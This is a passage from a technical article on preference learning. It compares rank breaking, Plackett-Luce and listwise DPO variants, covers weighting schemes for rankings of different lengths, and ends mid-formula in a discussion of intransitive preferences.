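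The results so far concern full rank breaking, but developers often keep only some of the pairs. The method may then be *inconsistent*, meaning that its estimates don't converge to the true scores as the data grow.

Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, found the exact condition under the Plackett-Luce model. A method that compares an answer with any lower-ranked answer must compare it with all of them. Zhao and Xia (2018), in *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models*, extended the condition to weighted pairs and to the pairwise likelihood, on which the usual reward-model loss is based. All the comparisons between an answer and those below it must have the same weight, but this weight can differ between ranks.

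The condition follows from the model's assumption that the annotator builds a ranking by repeatedly choosing the best of the remaining answers. At each step, the odds of choosing A over B are e^a to e^b, whatever else remains. Comparing the chosen answer with all the others left preserves these odds. If a method keeps only the comparisons with answers that finished in particular places, it selects its data partly by the outcome, because an answer's place depends on the annotator's judgments.

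Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, give an example with three answers for which e^a = 14, e^b = 5 and e^c = 1. They calculate what happens if a method keeps only the pair formed by the top two answers in each ranking. The table adds other selections for the same three answers, and each entry is the share of the selected comparisons that the first-named answer wins:

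| Pairs kept from each ranking | A over B | A over C | B over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 74% | 93% | 83% |
| All pairs | 74% | 93% | 83% |
| Best against a random other | 74% | 93% | 83% |
| Adjacent pairs | 72% | 87% | 82% |
| Best against worst | 88% | 98% | 86% |
| Top two only | 71% | 76% | 56% |

Full rank breaking passes the test because it compares every answer with all those below it at equal weight. Pairing the best answer with another chosen uniformly at random also passes, because over many rankings the best answer is compared equally often with the answers in each lower place. Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues point out that choosing a pair of ranks completely at random adds no bias either, so a developer can safely draw one random pair per prompt on each pass through the data.

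Using only adjacent pairs distorts the estimated scores, even though those pairs determine the whole order. A pairwise loss ignores the fact that the pairs form a chain. It compares A with C only when the two finish next to each other, and in those rankings C beats A more often than their scores imply. In *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (2013), Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues proved that adjacent pairs give consistent estimates only if all the true scores are equal. In their simulations, with up to 1,000 rankings of ten items drawn from the Plackett-Luce model, adjacent pairs gave larger errors than all pairs. Their estimation method differs from the usual reward-model loss, but Zhao and Xia's condition rules out adjacent pairs for that loss too.

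Keeping only the best and worst answers, which Tang and Feng describe as common in academic studies, also fails. In the example it exaggerates every difference. A and B are compared only when C ranks between them, which happens rarely and mostly when the annotator places B unusually low. A reward model trained on these pairs would converge to a gap of 1.95 points between A and B, instead of the true 1.03, and a gap of 1.85 points between B and C, instead of 1.61. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia prove that this selection is inconsistent for rankings of three or more answers in a broad family of models in which annotators sort answers by noisy scores, so the problem isn't limited to Plackett-Luce.

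The bias may still be tolerable. All the selections in the table put A first and C last, and Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues note that a biased estimate can recover the right order if the bias is small enough. For a reward model, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too, because the last stage of training weighs a higher score against the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If every gap were exaggerated by the same factor, a developer could offset this by strengthening the penalty, but that doesn't work when one gap nearly doubles and another grows by 15%.

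Ties can cause the same kind of bias. Suppose an annotator slightly prefers A to B but marks them as tied, and ranks both above C. Dropping the tied pair leaves A compared with C but not with B, which breaks the rule that an answer must be compared with every answer below it. A tie between the bottom two answers doesn't cause this bias, because A is still compared with both. Khetan and Oh call full rank breaking inconsistent because they are writing about *partial* rankings, in which the order of some items is unknown, so they don't contradict the result for complete rankings. But they assume that the positions of the gaps are fixed in advance, whereas annotators declare ties when two answers seem close, so the actual bias from dropping ties may be larger or smaller than their theory implies.

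A selection can pass the test without being useful. A method that kept only the last two answers in each ranking would be consistent, but it would need very many rankings to learn anything about the best answers. Khetan and Oh simulated a similar case with 1,024 items, in which each annotator saw 128 and ranked only the bottom eight. About 200 of the strongest items never appeared in any comparison.

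The test also depends on how annotators' errors are distributed. Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia show that full rank breaking is the only consistent choice if the errors follow a normal distribution instead of the Gumbel distribution, and Zhao and Xia show that all its pairs must then have equal weight. This is a good reason to keep all the pairs and weight them equally within a ranking when nobody knows which model fits the annotators better.

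### Weighting the pairs within a ranking

If the Plackett-Luce model does hold, the weights can differ between ranks, and some choices are more precise than others. Khetan and Oh derive a weight of 1/(K − p) for each pair in which the answer at rank p beats a lower-ranked one. With four answers this gives:

| Winner of the pair | Number of pairs | Weight of each pair | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
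| A (rank 1) | 3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| B (rank 2) | 2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| C (rank 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The whole ranking has a total weight of 3, and a ranking of K answers has a total weight of K − 1, one for each choice in the Plackett-Luce model. The annotator made a single decision in choosing A from four answers, and these weights count it once, even though it produces three pairs. With equal weights, A's three pairs would have half of the ranking's influence instead of a third.

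Under the equal-score assumptions used above, the variance with these weights is 1 + H_(K−1)/(K − 1), where H_(K−1) is the (K − 1)th harmonic number. The weights raise the efficiency of the pairwise loss from 94% to 97% for four answers and from 87.5% to 97% for nine. Weights of 1/(K − p + 1) would raise it to 100% in this special case, because the slopes of the pairwise loss would then be proportional to those of the Plackett-Luce loss.

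Khetan and Oh tested their weights on simulated rankings in which 128,000 annotators each saw 128 of 1,024 items and ranked their favourites. The weighted pairwise estimate was as accurate as the full Plackett-Luce estimate, and both were better than a pairwise estimate with equal weights. Zhao and Xia got a different result when they simulated complete rankings of ten items whose true scores ranged over up to five points. With many rankings, an algorithm based on the full Plackett-Luce likelihood was more accurate than the pairwise estimate with Khetan and Oh's weights, but slower. Zhao and Xia's own method, which also gives more weight to pairs of items with similar scores, was between the two in both accuracy and speed.

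Differences of this size may not matter much with real preferences. Khetan and Oh used a dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, and measured how well each method's overall ranking agreed with the individual ones, on a scale from −1 to 1. With all 5,000 rankings, their weighted pairs and the full Plackett-Luce estimate both scored 0.309. With 500 rankings, the weighted pairs scored 0.291 and the full estimate scored 0.306. But estimating an overall ranking of ten items from thousands of rankings is an easy problem, and a reward model has far more parameters to learn.

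### How much more a longer ranking should count

Weights within a ranking have a modest effect, but weights between rankings can matter far more when the rankings differ greatly in length. Khetan and Oh simulated a dataset in which 1,024 annotators each listed their top eight out of 128 items, and 81,920 others each picked the best item from a smaller set. When the smaller sets contained two items, weighting all pairs equally gave a mean squared error roughly ten times as large as weighting them by 1/(K − p).

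This happened because each list of the top eight out of 128 produces 988 pairs, so the 1,024 long lists supplied 93% of all the pairs. But those lists contained only 8,192 choices, while the other annotators made 81,920. Pooling the pairs therefore gave little weight to the annotators who had provided most of the information. The effect should be much smaller in preference data for language models, where a nine-answer ranking has only six times as many pairs as a four-answer ranking, compared with 988 times in this simulation.

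The next table compares the weight of a ranking of nine answers with that of a ranking of four under several rules. The units differ between rows, so only the ratios are comparable:

| Rule | Weight for K = 4 | Weight for K = 9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled pairs | 6 | 36 | 6 |
| Plackett-Luce loss, in equivalent independent pairs | 3.8 | 12.3 | 3.2 |
| Full rank breaking, in equivalent independent pairs | 3.6 | 10.8 | 3 |
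| Khetan and Oh's weights | 3 | 8 | 2.7 |
| Summed pair losses divided by K | 1.5 | 4 | 2.7 |
| Summed pair losses divided by K − 1 | 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Per-prompt averaging | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The Plackett-Luce row assumes that the program adds up the rankings' losses without dividing by their length. The loss then automatically gives longer rankings more weight, in proportion to the information they contain when the scores are equal. In all the calculations based on information, the longer ranking has about three times the weight of the shorter one. Pooling makes that ratio about twice as large, and per-prompt averaging makes it about a third as large.

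The earlier example had 1,000 prompts with four answers and 1,000 with nine. If we again assume shared linear features and nearly equal scores, a pairwise loss gives the most precise estimates when each prompt is weighted by its number of equivalent independent pairs, so a nine-answer prompt gets three times the weight of a four-answer prompt. Relative to these weights, pooling has an efficiency of 94%. Per-prompt averaging, the usual correction for pooling, has an efficiency of 75%, so it would need a third more prompts to match the precision of the best weights.

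Dividing each prompt's summed pair losses by K does better than either, with an efficiency above 99%. It is as easy to program as per-prompt averaging. Because it weights all pairs within a ranking equally, it also remains consistent if the annotators' errors are normal instead of Gumbel. In one proof, Khetan and Oh also weight each pair by 1/K, as a simpler but slightly less precise substitute for 1/(K − p).

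But the ratio of three depends on the assumption that an annotator's errors on different answers are unrelated. Someone who misreads the prompt, or has unusual tastes, may misjudge all nine answers in the same way, and ranking more answers won't average this out. If such shared errors were much larger than the others, a developer would learn hardly more from a ranking of nine than from a ranking of four, and per-prompt averaging would be close to the most precise choice. Pooling would be right at the opposite extreme, where the annotator judged every pair afresh. Khetan and Oh's simulations can't show where real annotators fall between these extremes, because they draw every ranking from the Plackett-Luce model, which has no shared errors.

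Precision is also only one reason to choose particular weights. Annotators may have ranked nine answers to some prompts because the answers were short, or because a particular contractor handled that batch. Neither reason makes those prompts more important to the people who will use the model. If one scoring function suits every prompt, the weights mainly affect how much data the developer needs. But if the model can't fit all the prompts equally well, the weights also influence which ones it fits best, so the developer has to decide which prompts matter most.

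## Methods that train on whole ranked lists

Since 2023, researchers have designed several variants of DPO that train a language model on a whole ranked list instead of separate pairs. These methods change how much each answer in a ranking counts relative to the others, but most still give a ranking of nine answers several times the weight of a ranking of four.

### The Plackett-Luce form of DPO

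Rafailov and colleagues sketched a listwise version when they introduced DPO, although they reported no experiments with it, as Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024) point out in *LiPO*. For four answers, the loss is

loss = −log P(A over B over C over D)

Here P is the Plackett-Luce probability of the ranking, calculated from DPO's scores, which compare the model in training with its frozen reference copy. DPO needs no separate reward model because its score differs from the reward only by an amount that is the same for every answer to a prompt, and this amount cancels when two of those answers are compared. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) note in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* that it also cancels at every stage of the Plackett-Luce product. With two answers, the product reduces to one factor, which gives ordinary DPO.

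At the start of training the model and its reference copy are identical, so all the scores are zero. The slope of the loss then determines how hard the first update pushes each score up or down. An answer gains from the choice it wins and loses from each choice it takes part in and doesn't win:

| Answer | Choice from four | Choice from three | Choice from two | Total push, Plackett-Luce | Total push, sum of six pairwise losses |
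|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3/4 | | | +0.75 | +1.5 |
| B | −1/4 | +2/3 | | +0.42 | +0.5 |
| C | −1/4 | −1/3 | +1/2 | −0.08 | −0.5 |
| D | −1/4 | −1/3 | −1/2 | −1.08 | −1.5 |

The pairwise loss moves scores up and down symmetrically, but the Plackett-Luce loss lowers the worst answer's score more than it raises the best one's, and barely changes the third's. This matters more for DPO than for a reward model, because lowering an answer's score in DPO makes the language model less likely to write it. If D was a good answer that came last in a strong list, the model learns to avoid an answer it should still give.

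The loss depends only on differences between scores, so it can also fall while every answer in the list becomes less probable, as long as the worse ones lose more probability. In *Learning to Rank Caption Chains for Video-Text Alignment*, Blume, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe videos and had to add an ordinary next-word prediction loss to stop the models' writing ability from collapsing.

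### Preference ranking optimization

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, proposed PRO, one of the first methods to train a language model on whole rankings. At each step, its ranking loss contrasts the best remaining answer with the rest. This gives the same factors as Plackett-Luce, but PRO scores each answer by its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). It has no reference copy, so the scores aren't equal at the start.

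PRO also adds a supervised loss that trains the model to write the best answer. Song and colleagues set its weight to 0.05 × (K − 1)², which is 0.05 for two answers, 0.45 for four and 3.2 for nine. All the rankings in each of their datasets had the same length, so the weight was constant within a run. If a dataset had rankings of different lengths and a developer applied this rule to each one, the supervised term for a nine-answer prompt would count 7.1 times as much as that for a four-answer prompt, compared with six times for pooled pairs.

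A refinement uses a separate reward model to take account of how much better one answer is than another. At each step it multiplies the score of every lower answer by its reward gap to the current best, and the score of the best by the largest of these gaps. The multipliers are the inverse of what Song and colleagues call temperatures, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) presents PRO with them built in. For two answers the ranking loss becomes

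loss = −log σ(reward gap × score difference)

When the scores are equal, a prompt with a reward gap of two therefore gets twice the weight of a prompt with a gap of one. A prompt's weight now depends on both the number of answers and how far apart their rewards are.

The temperatures were meant to penalize much worse answers more heavily, but with longer lists they can do the opposite. Suppose answers A, B, C and D have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and each has an average log-probability of −1. Multiplying D's negative score by its large reward gap makes the score more negative, so D already counts as unlikely in the formula. The first step then pushes B down by 0.61, C by 0.45 and D by only 0.25. Song and colleagues still report that the temperatures improved their results, especially without the supervised loss.

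The researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA-7B on HH-RLHF, a public set of dialogues with two answers each, and graded the results with a second reward model. PRO scored 55.4 and DPO 52.8. With only two answers, PRO's ranking loss is itself a pairwise loss, so its lead must come from something else, such as the way it scores answers or its supervised term. They then added a third answer to each prompt and had a reward model rank all three. When the third answer came from the model Alpaca, DPO was slightly ahead (59.3 against 58.7). When it came from ChatGPT, PRO led by 68.0 to 64.1. The gains from adding a third answer don't show how much the longer ranking helped, because although the prompts stayed the same, the quality of the training text also changed, and PRO's supervised loss benefits directly from a better top answer.

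### Weighting pairs by their effect on a ranking metric

Liu and colleagues took a different approach, borrowed from web search. Their method, LiPO-λ, keeps the pairwise DPO loss for every pair but multiplies it by a weight:

weight of a pair = |gain of first − gain of second| × |1/log(1 + position of first) − 1/log(1 + position of second)|

The weight on a pair of answers is the amount by which discounted cumulative gain, a standard search metric, would change if the two swapped places. The metric uses each answer's gain, which is 2^label − 1 for a quality label between 0 and 1, and its position in the order given by the model's current scores. It counts the top positions most, so an error there gets more weight than one lower down.

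For rankings made by people, Liu and colleagues derive the labels from the share of comparisons an answer wins, counting a comparison with itself as half a win. A ranking of four gives labels of 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125, which lead to these shares of the total weight:

| Pair | Equal weights | LiPO-λ, model's order correct | LiPO-λ, model's order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 17% | 12% | 2% |
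| A over C | 17% | 29% | 12% |
| A over D | 17% | 45% | 48% |
| B over C | 17% | 3% | 4% |
| B over D | 17% | 10% | 26% |
| C over D | 17% | 2% | 9% |

When the model's order is correct, the three pairs that include A have 85% of the total weight. The weights change during training, and a pair counts for more when one of its answers is wrongly near the top. The total weight also grows with the length of the list. With nine answers instead of four, it is 4.6 times as large if the model's order is correct, and about four times as large on average if the order is random.

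In the main experiments, a small language model (T5-large, with 770 million parameters) wrote eight answers to each prompt and a larger model ranked them. The pairwise DPO baseline used all the pairs from the same lists with equal weights, so this is a fairer test than most. The results are win rates against a reference text, as judged by Google's PaLM 2:

| Loss | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues |
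|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| DPO, Plackett-Luce | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| LiPO-λ | 68.3% | 47.9% |

Plackett-Luce did no better than equally weighted pairs. LiPO-λ did best, and people comparing the three methods' summaries chose its summary 40% of the time, against 19% for pairwise DPO and 16% for Plackett-Luce. But LiPO-λ also used information about how much better each answer was than the next, which the other two losses ignore. The methods may also have trained for different numbers of updates, because the researchers kept the checkpoint from each run that had the highest win rate under the larger model.

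A test on OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that people had ranked, removed the advantage of the richer labels. With three answers per prompt, LiPO-λ won 27.1% of comparisons, pairwise DPO 25.5% and Plackett-Luce 23.5%. The test set had only 155 prompts, so the gap between LiPO-λ and pairwise DPO is about two and a half prompts. Each comparison of methods used lists of a single length, so none of these results shows how to weight long rankings against short ones.

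Later in 2024, *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* proposed another loss based on a ranking metric. Its average score over four evaluations was 80.9, against 79.4 for the Plackett-Luce loss and 77.5 for ApproxNDCG, an older metric-based loss. Using the whole list therefore doesn't guarantee a better result, since ApproxNDCG scored lower than Plackett-Luce.

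### Recipes that keep one pair per prompt

At the other extreme, a developer can collect several answers for each prompt and train on a single pair of them. The best-known example is Zephyr, a chat model that a Hugging Face team trained with DPO in 2023. The team used UltraFeedback, which has four answers to each prompt from different models, rated by GPT-4. They paired the highest-rated answer with one of the other three, chosen at random.

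Pairing the top-ranked answer with one other answer chosen at random turns a ranking of A over B over C over D into A over B, A over C or A over D, each with a probability of one third. Each ranking gives one pair, so a prompt's weight doesn't grow with K, the number of ranked answers, and the choice of pair adds no bias under the Plackett-Luce model. However, this method loses information because it never compares B, C and D with each other on that prompt. When the answers are about equally good, it keeps roughly a quarter of the information in a ranking of four.

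### Why a listwise loss does not equalize prompts

A listwise loss treats each ranking as one training example, but it can still give more weight to prompts with longer rankings. When the scores are equal, the Plackett-Luce loss for K answers is log K!, which is 3.2 for four answers and 12.8 for nine. If a program adds up or averages these losses over prompts, the nine-answer ranking initially contributes four times as much loss as the four-answer one.

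The size of a loss is not the size of its influence, however. A developer could subtract log K! from every ranking's loss, so that all rankings started at zero, and training would proceed exactly as before. Only the slopes affect the updates. The next table gives both the starting loss and the total upward push, which is the sum of the positive pushes on the scores at the start of training (the downward pushes add up to the same amount):

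| Method | Starting loss, K = 4 | Starting loss, K = 9 | Ratio | Upward push, K = 4 | Upward push, K = 9 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, summed | 4.16 | 24.95 | 6.0 | 2.00 | 10.00 | 5.0 |
| LiPO-λ, model's order correct | 0.94 | 4.32 | 4.6 | 0.59 | 2.77 | 4.7 |
| Plackett-Luce | 3.18 | 12.80 | 4.0 | 1.17 | 2.99 | 2.6 |
| Plackett-Luce divided by K − 1 | 1.06 | 1.60 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.96 |
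| All pairs, per-prompt averaging | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| One pair per prompt | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |

The Plackett-Luce loss reduces but does not remove the imbalance between long and short rankings. Dividing the loss by K − 1, the number of choices in a ranking, makes their gradients nearly equal in size, though their starting losses still differ by half.

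Even the push on the scores only roughly indicates how far the parameters move. If a prompt's answers are nearly identical, parameter changes that raise A's score also raise D's, so the pushes mostly cancel. A ranking's influence also changes during training. Once the model gives a ranking a high probability, the loss and its slope become small, so a short ranking that the model keeps getting wrong can have more effect than a long one it has learned.

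Many developers now avoid ranking losses when they have several answers to a prompt. *Follow the Winners* (de Vries, Lawrence and Dai, 2026) describes a popular method, GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and uses the group's results as a baseline for judging each one. Developers normally choose one group size for the whole run, so K doesn't vary between prompts.

### What longer rankings add in theory

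In *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Lee, Yi and Oh (2025) asked whether longer rankings provably help. In their setting, the algorithm collects its own data over T rounds. In each round it receives a random prompt, selects up to K answers from a larger set and receives a ranking of them. The rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model, and an answer's reward is a linear function of d known features. After the last round, the algorithm chooses one answer for each prompt. Its *suboptimality gap* is the average difference in reward between the best answer and the chosen one.

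Earlier guarantees, such as the bound with a factor of K², became weaker as K increased. Lee and colleagues prove one that improves. If every ranking has K answers and T is large, the gap is at most of the order of

d / √(T × K)

This bound omits logarithmic factors. Going from two answers to eight halves it, as would collecting four times as many pairs. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do better than the order of d / (K√T). The two bounds differ by a factor of √K, so longer lists could help more than the first bound guarantees.

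The guarantee compares rankings of different lengths at an equal number of rounds, so annotators read more answers when the rankings are longer. The bound depends on the data only through T × K, the total number of answers in all the rankings. A thousand rankings of eight answers and four thousand pairs both contain 8,000 answers, so they have the same bound. Long rankings therefore have no advantage under this theorem when the annotation cost depends on the number of answers. They do have an advantage when reading each new prompt is expensive, which was the original reason for collecting rankings.

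The M-AUPO algorithm selects the set of answers with the highest average uncertainty. Lee and colleagues built one version with the Plackett-Luce loss and one with full rank breaking. Their guarantees have the same leading term, but the remaining term, which shrinks faster as T grows, is K⁴ times larger for the Plackett-Luce version.

The simulation used 100 prompts, 100 possible answers and five features, and the researchers averaged the results over 20 runs of 200 rounds. They tested rankings of K = 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10 answers, and longer rankings led to smaller gaps under both the Plackett-Luce and rank-breaking losses. With five answers, the final gap was 0.04 for Plackett-Luce and 0.02 for rank breaking.

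The experiments also used 5,000 prompts from each of two real datasets, TREC-DL, which has 100 candidate answers per question, and Nectar, which has seven. The features came from the language model Gemma-2B, and a reward model produced the rankings in place of people. Over about 20,000 rounds, the gap again shrank as K rose from 2 to 7. With three answers, M-AUPO reached a gap of 0.22 on TREC-DL and 0.17 on Nectar, compared with 0.29 and 0.21 for choosing answers at random. On Nectar, the algorithm could request rankings of fewer than K answers, and with K set to 7 it requested rankings of 4.8 on average.

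In all these experiments, a larger K meant more ranked answers and more updates in the same number of rounds. The experiments therefore confirm that a longer ranking is more useful than a shorter one, but not that it is more useful per answer. The researchers tested only rank breaking on the real datasets, so the comparison between the two losses uses only simulated data.

### Why rank breaking can do better in practice

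Rank breaking outperformed the full likelihood in a simulation where the Plackett-Luce model was exactly right, even though the full likelihood is the more efficient method in that case. That efficiency advantage is small for short rankings, and it depends on both methods fitting the same data as well as possible. In M-AUPO, the two losses also led to different choices of answers and different numbers of updates.

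The Plackett-Luce version has to average over the possible rankings to select answers, and it approximated that average with only five random samples. The rank-breaking version computes its selection rule exactly. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference in results to the approximation, and another part of their experiment supports this. When an algorithm picked five answers at random, with no selection rule to approximate, the gaps were 0.08 with Plackett-Luce and 0.07 with rank breaking. The losses therefore seem to explain only a small part of the difference.

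The selection step also explains the difference in speed. With ten answers, 200 rounds took 6.9 seconds with Plackett-Luce and 1.3 seconds with rank breaking, even though rank breaking makes more updates. For a ranking of five answers, rank breaking makes ten updates, one for each pair, while Plackett-Luce makes five, one for each of the four choices and a last one that changes nothing. Making more, smaller updates may help an algorithm that processes each ranking only once.

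Neither advantage necessarily applies when a language model is trained on a fixed dataset. Such training has no selection step, and a program that groups pairs by prompt makes the same number of updates with either loss. The two losses should then perform about equally well, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiments with lists of eight.

Katkuri and colleagues provide another close comparison, because both losses had the same ranking lengths and the same number of queries to the vision-language model. These are the robot arms' average success rates over five runs:

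| Task | Answers ranked (K) | Plackett-Luce | Rank breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 3 | 74% | 83% |
| | 4 | 86% | 84% |
| | 5 | 81% | 89% |
| Close a door | 3 | 40% | 44% |
| | 4 | 48% | 52% |
| | 5 | 54% | 47% |
| Press a button | 3 | 22% | 36% |
| | 4 | 41% | 45% |
| | 5 | 26% | 7% |

Rank breaking did better in six of the nine comparisons, but none of the differences was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. The largest, 26% against 7%, had a p-value of 0.045 before the correction and 0.405 after it. Katkuri and colleagues read this result as a sign that the full ranking can help with longer lists. The evidence for this is weak, because there were five runs per condition and the result for the drawer was the opposite.

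They also compared rankings with ordinary pairs, giving each method four comparison groups per training round. This meant eight images per round for the pairwise methods and between 12 and 20 for the listwise methods. Ordinary pairwise training still reached 89% success at opening the drawer, matching the best listwise method. The listwise methods did better on the other two tasks, but because they used more images, their lead doesn't show that rankings make better use of each image.

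### Near-certain preferences

Another argument for lists concerns robustness. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, studied what happens when some preferences are almost certain. Suppose a Bradley-Terry model has learned that A beats C about 99% of the time and that C beats B only 2% of the time. These two probabilities determine how often A should beat B:

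odds of A over B = (odds of A over C) × (odds of C over B)

If the model estimates that A beats C 98.01% of the time, the odds are about 49 to 1, and A beats B 50% of the time. If the estimate is 99.99%, the odds are 9,999 to 1, and A beats B 99.5% of the time. (Xu and Kankanhalli print 96%, but their formula gives 99.5%.) Two reward models could agree within two percentage points on every pair in their training data and still disagree completely about a pair outside it.

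Xu and Kankanhalli prove that this sensitivity occurs over a smaller range of probabilities in a Plackett-Luce model with three or more answers than in the Bradley-Terry model. They conclude that longer rankings may make models more robust. But the theorem does not show that training on lists produces more reliable scores, because it compares the probability of a pair with the probability of an entire ranking. A ranking's probability is a product of several factors below one, which limits how fast it can change. The chance that A beats B under Plackett-Luce depends on their two scores in the same way as under Bradley-Terry, so it is just as sensitive.

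Their experiment doesn't test this either, because it used only pairwise DPO. They trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences about dogs, cats and birds. One preference stayed at 99% while a second varied from 0% to 100%, and the training data never compared the remaining pair. Fairly small changes in the data moved the model from almost never preferring one animal in that pair to almost always preferring it. Some jumps occurred outside the range the theory predicts. Xu and Kankanhalli suggest that the model's existing biases or difficulties in training may be the cause.

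### Rankings that contain errors

Wu and colleagues tested directly how listwise training copes with wrong rankings. They also proposed a loss that mixes the observed ranking with the one the model currently finds least likely:

robust loss = (1 − ρ) × Plackett-Luce loss of the observed ranking + ρ × Plackett-Luce loss of the least likely ranking

The least likely ranking is the model's own order reversed, so finding it only requires sorting the scores. With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 1.16 for the model's order and 7.16 for the reverse, and the robust loss with ρ = 0.05 is 1.46. The reversed ranking's loss grows as the scores move apart, so including it discourages overconfidence in any order. It does not equalize prompts, because with equal scores both losses are log K!, which still grows with K.

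The researchers trained two sizes of the language model Qwen3 on UltraFeedback's four-answer lists and deliberately corrupted some of the rankings. They then measured how well each model ordered the answers to new prompts, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none on average. In the last row, they moved a lower-ranked answer to the top of every training ranking:

| Training rankings | Model | Pairwise DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 |
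|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.6 billion parameters | 0.298 | 0.288 | 0.276 |
| Correct | 8 billion parameters | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest pair swapped in every ranking | 8 billion parameters | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Wrong answer on top in every ranking | 8 billion parameters | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

The larger model did better with Plackett-Luce, while the smaller one did slightly better with pairs when the rankings were correct. The pairwise baseline compared a chosen answer with a rejected one, so unless it kept all six pairs, it had less of each ranking to learn from. This could explain much of the last row. If the corruption changes A over B over C over D into D over A over B over C, every pair that D wins is wrong, but A over B, A over C and B over C are still right. Full rank breaking would keep those three pairs too. The results suggest that keeping the rest of the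 ranking helps when the top is unreliable, but they don't show that Plackett-Luce uses those lower ranks better than a sum over all pairs.

In a second experiment, the language model wrote new answers during training and a reward model ranked them. Lengthening the lists from two answers to four did not help by itself. The reward model preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's answers to those of its starting point 67.2% of the time after training on pairs and 65.6% after training on lists of four. Adding the robust term, with ρ = 0.05, raised these figures to 69.5% and 71.9%. The longer lists were then only 2.4 points ahead and required twice as many answers per prompt, so the results don't show that they were a better use of computing time.

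### Lists with a known order

Human rankings contain mistakes and near-ties, which makes it hard to tell whether poor results come from the method or the data. Blume and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing lists whose order was certain. They started with an accurate description of a video and had Claude, Anthropic's language model, add errors to it one at a time. Each caption contained all the errors of the one before it plus one more, so the number of errors determined its rank.

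They trained two small vision-language models on these chains, using either the Plackett-Luce form of DPO on the whole chain or ordinary DPO on its top two captions. By default, each run had 1,000 updates with eight chains per update, so both methods used the same number of prompts, but Plackett-Luce used more captions. On one set of videos, an AI judge scored the captions' relevance from one to ten. The average score was 7.57 with ordinary DPO and 7.67 with Plackett-Luce for one model, and 7.33 and 7.46 for the other. People preferred the captions from the model trained with Plackett-Luce 56% of the time.

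The DPO baseline was also difficult to learn from because it used only the top two captions, which differ by a single error, and left out the more obviously wrong ones further down. A third method used every caption but only contrasted the best with the rest. People preferred the method trained on the full ranking to this one 53% of the time, so the order of the lower captions may have helped a little.

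Blume and colleagues came closer to testing Plackett-Luce against rank breaking when they tried a hinge loss averaged over all the pairs in a chain. Its relevance scores were 7.58 and 7.34, below the 7.67 and 7.46 for Plackett-Luce. But this hinge loss penalizes a pair only if the model scores the worse caption higher, while the usual pairwise loss keeps widening the gap even after the pair is in the right order. This difference between the losses, rather than splitting the chain into pairs, may explain the lower scores.

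The ranking loss's advantage over DPO also depended on which parts of the model the researchers trained. When they froze the part of the second model that processes video and trained only the language part, the ranking loss scored 7.34 for relevance and DPO scored 7.33. When they trained both parts, the ranking loss scored 7.46 and DPO scored 7.35.

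## When preferences do not form a consistent order

The Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models give each answer a single score. Scores always form an order, so neither model can describe *intransitivity*, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such a cycle can come from one person who judges by several criteria, from random error, or from a group whose members each have a consistent order but disagree. More data gradually removes the cycles that come from random error, but not the others.

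### Where circular preferences come from

Suppose an annotator cares about accuracy, clarity and brevity, and prefers whichever of two answers is better on at least two of them. Three answers compare as follows:

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Suppose an annotator prefers whichever response wins on most of three criteria. If A beats B on accuracy and brevity, B beats C on accuracy and clarity, and C beats A on clarity and brevity, this sensible rule produces a cycle even though the annotator applies it consistently. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, credit the example to Kenneth May, who observed in 1954 that preferences based on several features are often intransitive. An annotator who uses one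 criterion at a time but changes it from pair to pair can produce the same cycle.

Circles of this kind are easy to find in benchmark results. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, and decided which of two models was better by a vote among three metrics. The three were drawn from six metrics, including accuracy, running time and output length. In 51 subjects, at least one set of three metrics produced a circle among three models. The search covered every possible set of three metrics, so the result doesn't show how often a typical comparison is circular.

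Random error can produce a circle even if the annotator's underlying scores are consistent. If answers A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0 and the annotator judges each pair separately, the Bradley-Terry model gives a 6.4% chance of the circle A over B, B over C, C over A. The opposite circle is equally likely, so about one in eight sets of three judgments is circular. If the three answers are equally good, the share rises to one in four.

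The two circles are equally likely whatever the scores are. The probability of either one is

(e^a × e^b × e^c) / [(e^a + e^b) × (e^b + e^c) × (e^a + e^c)]

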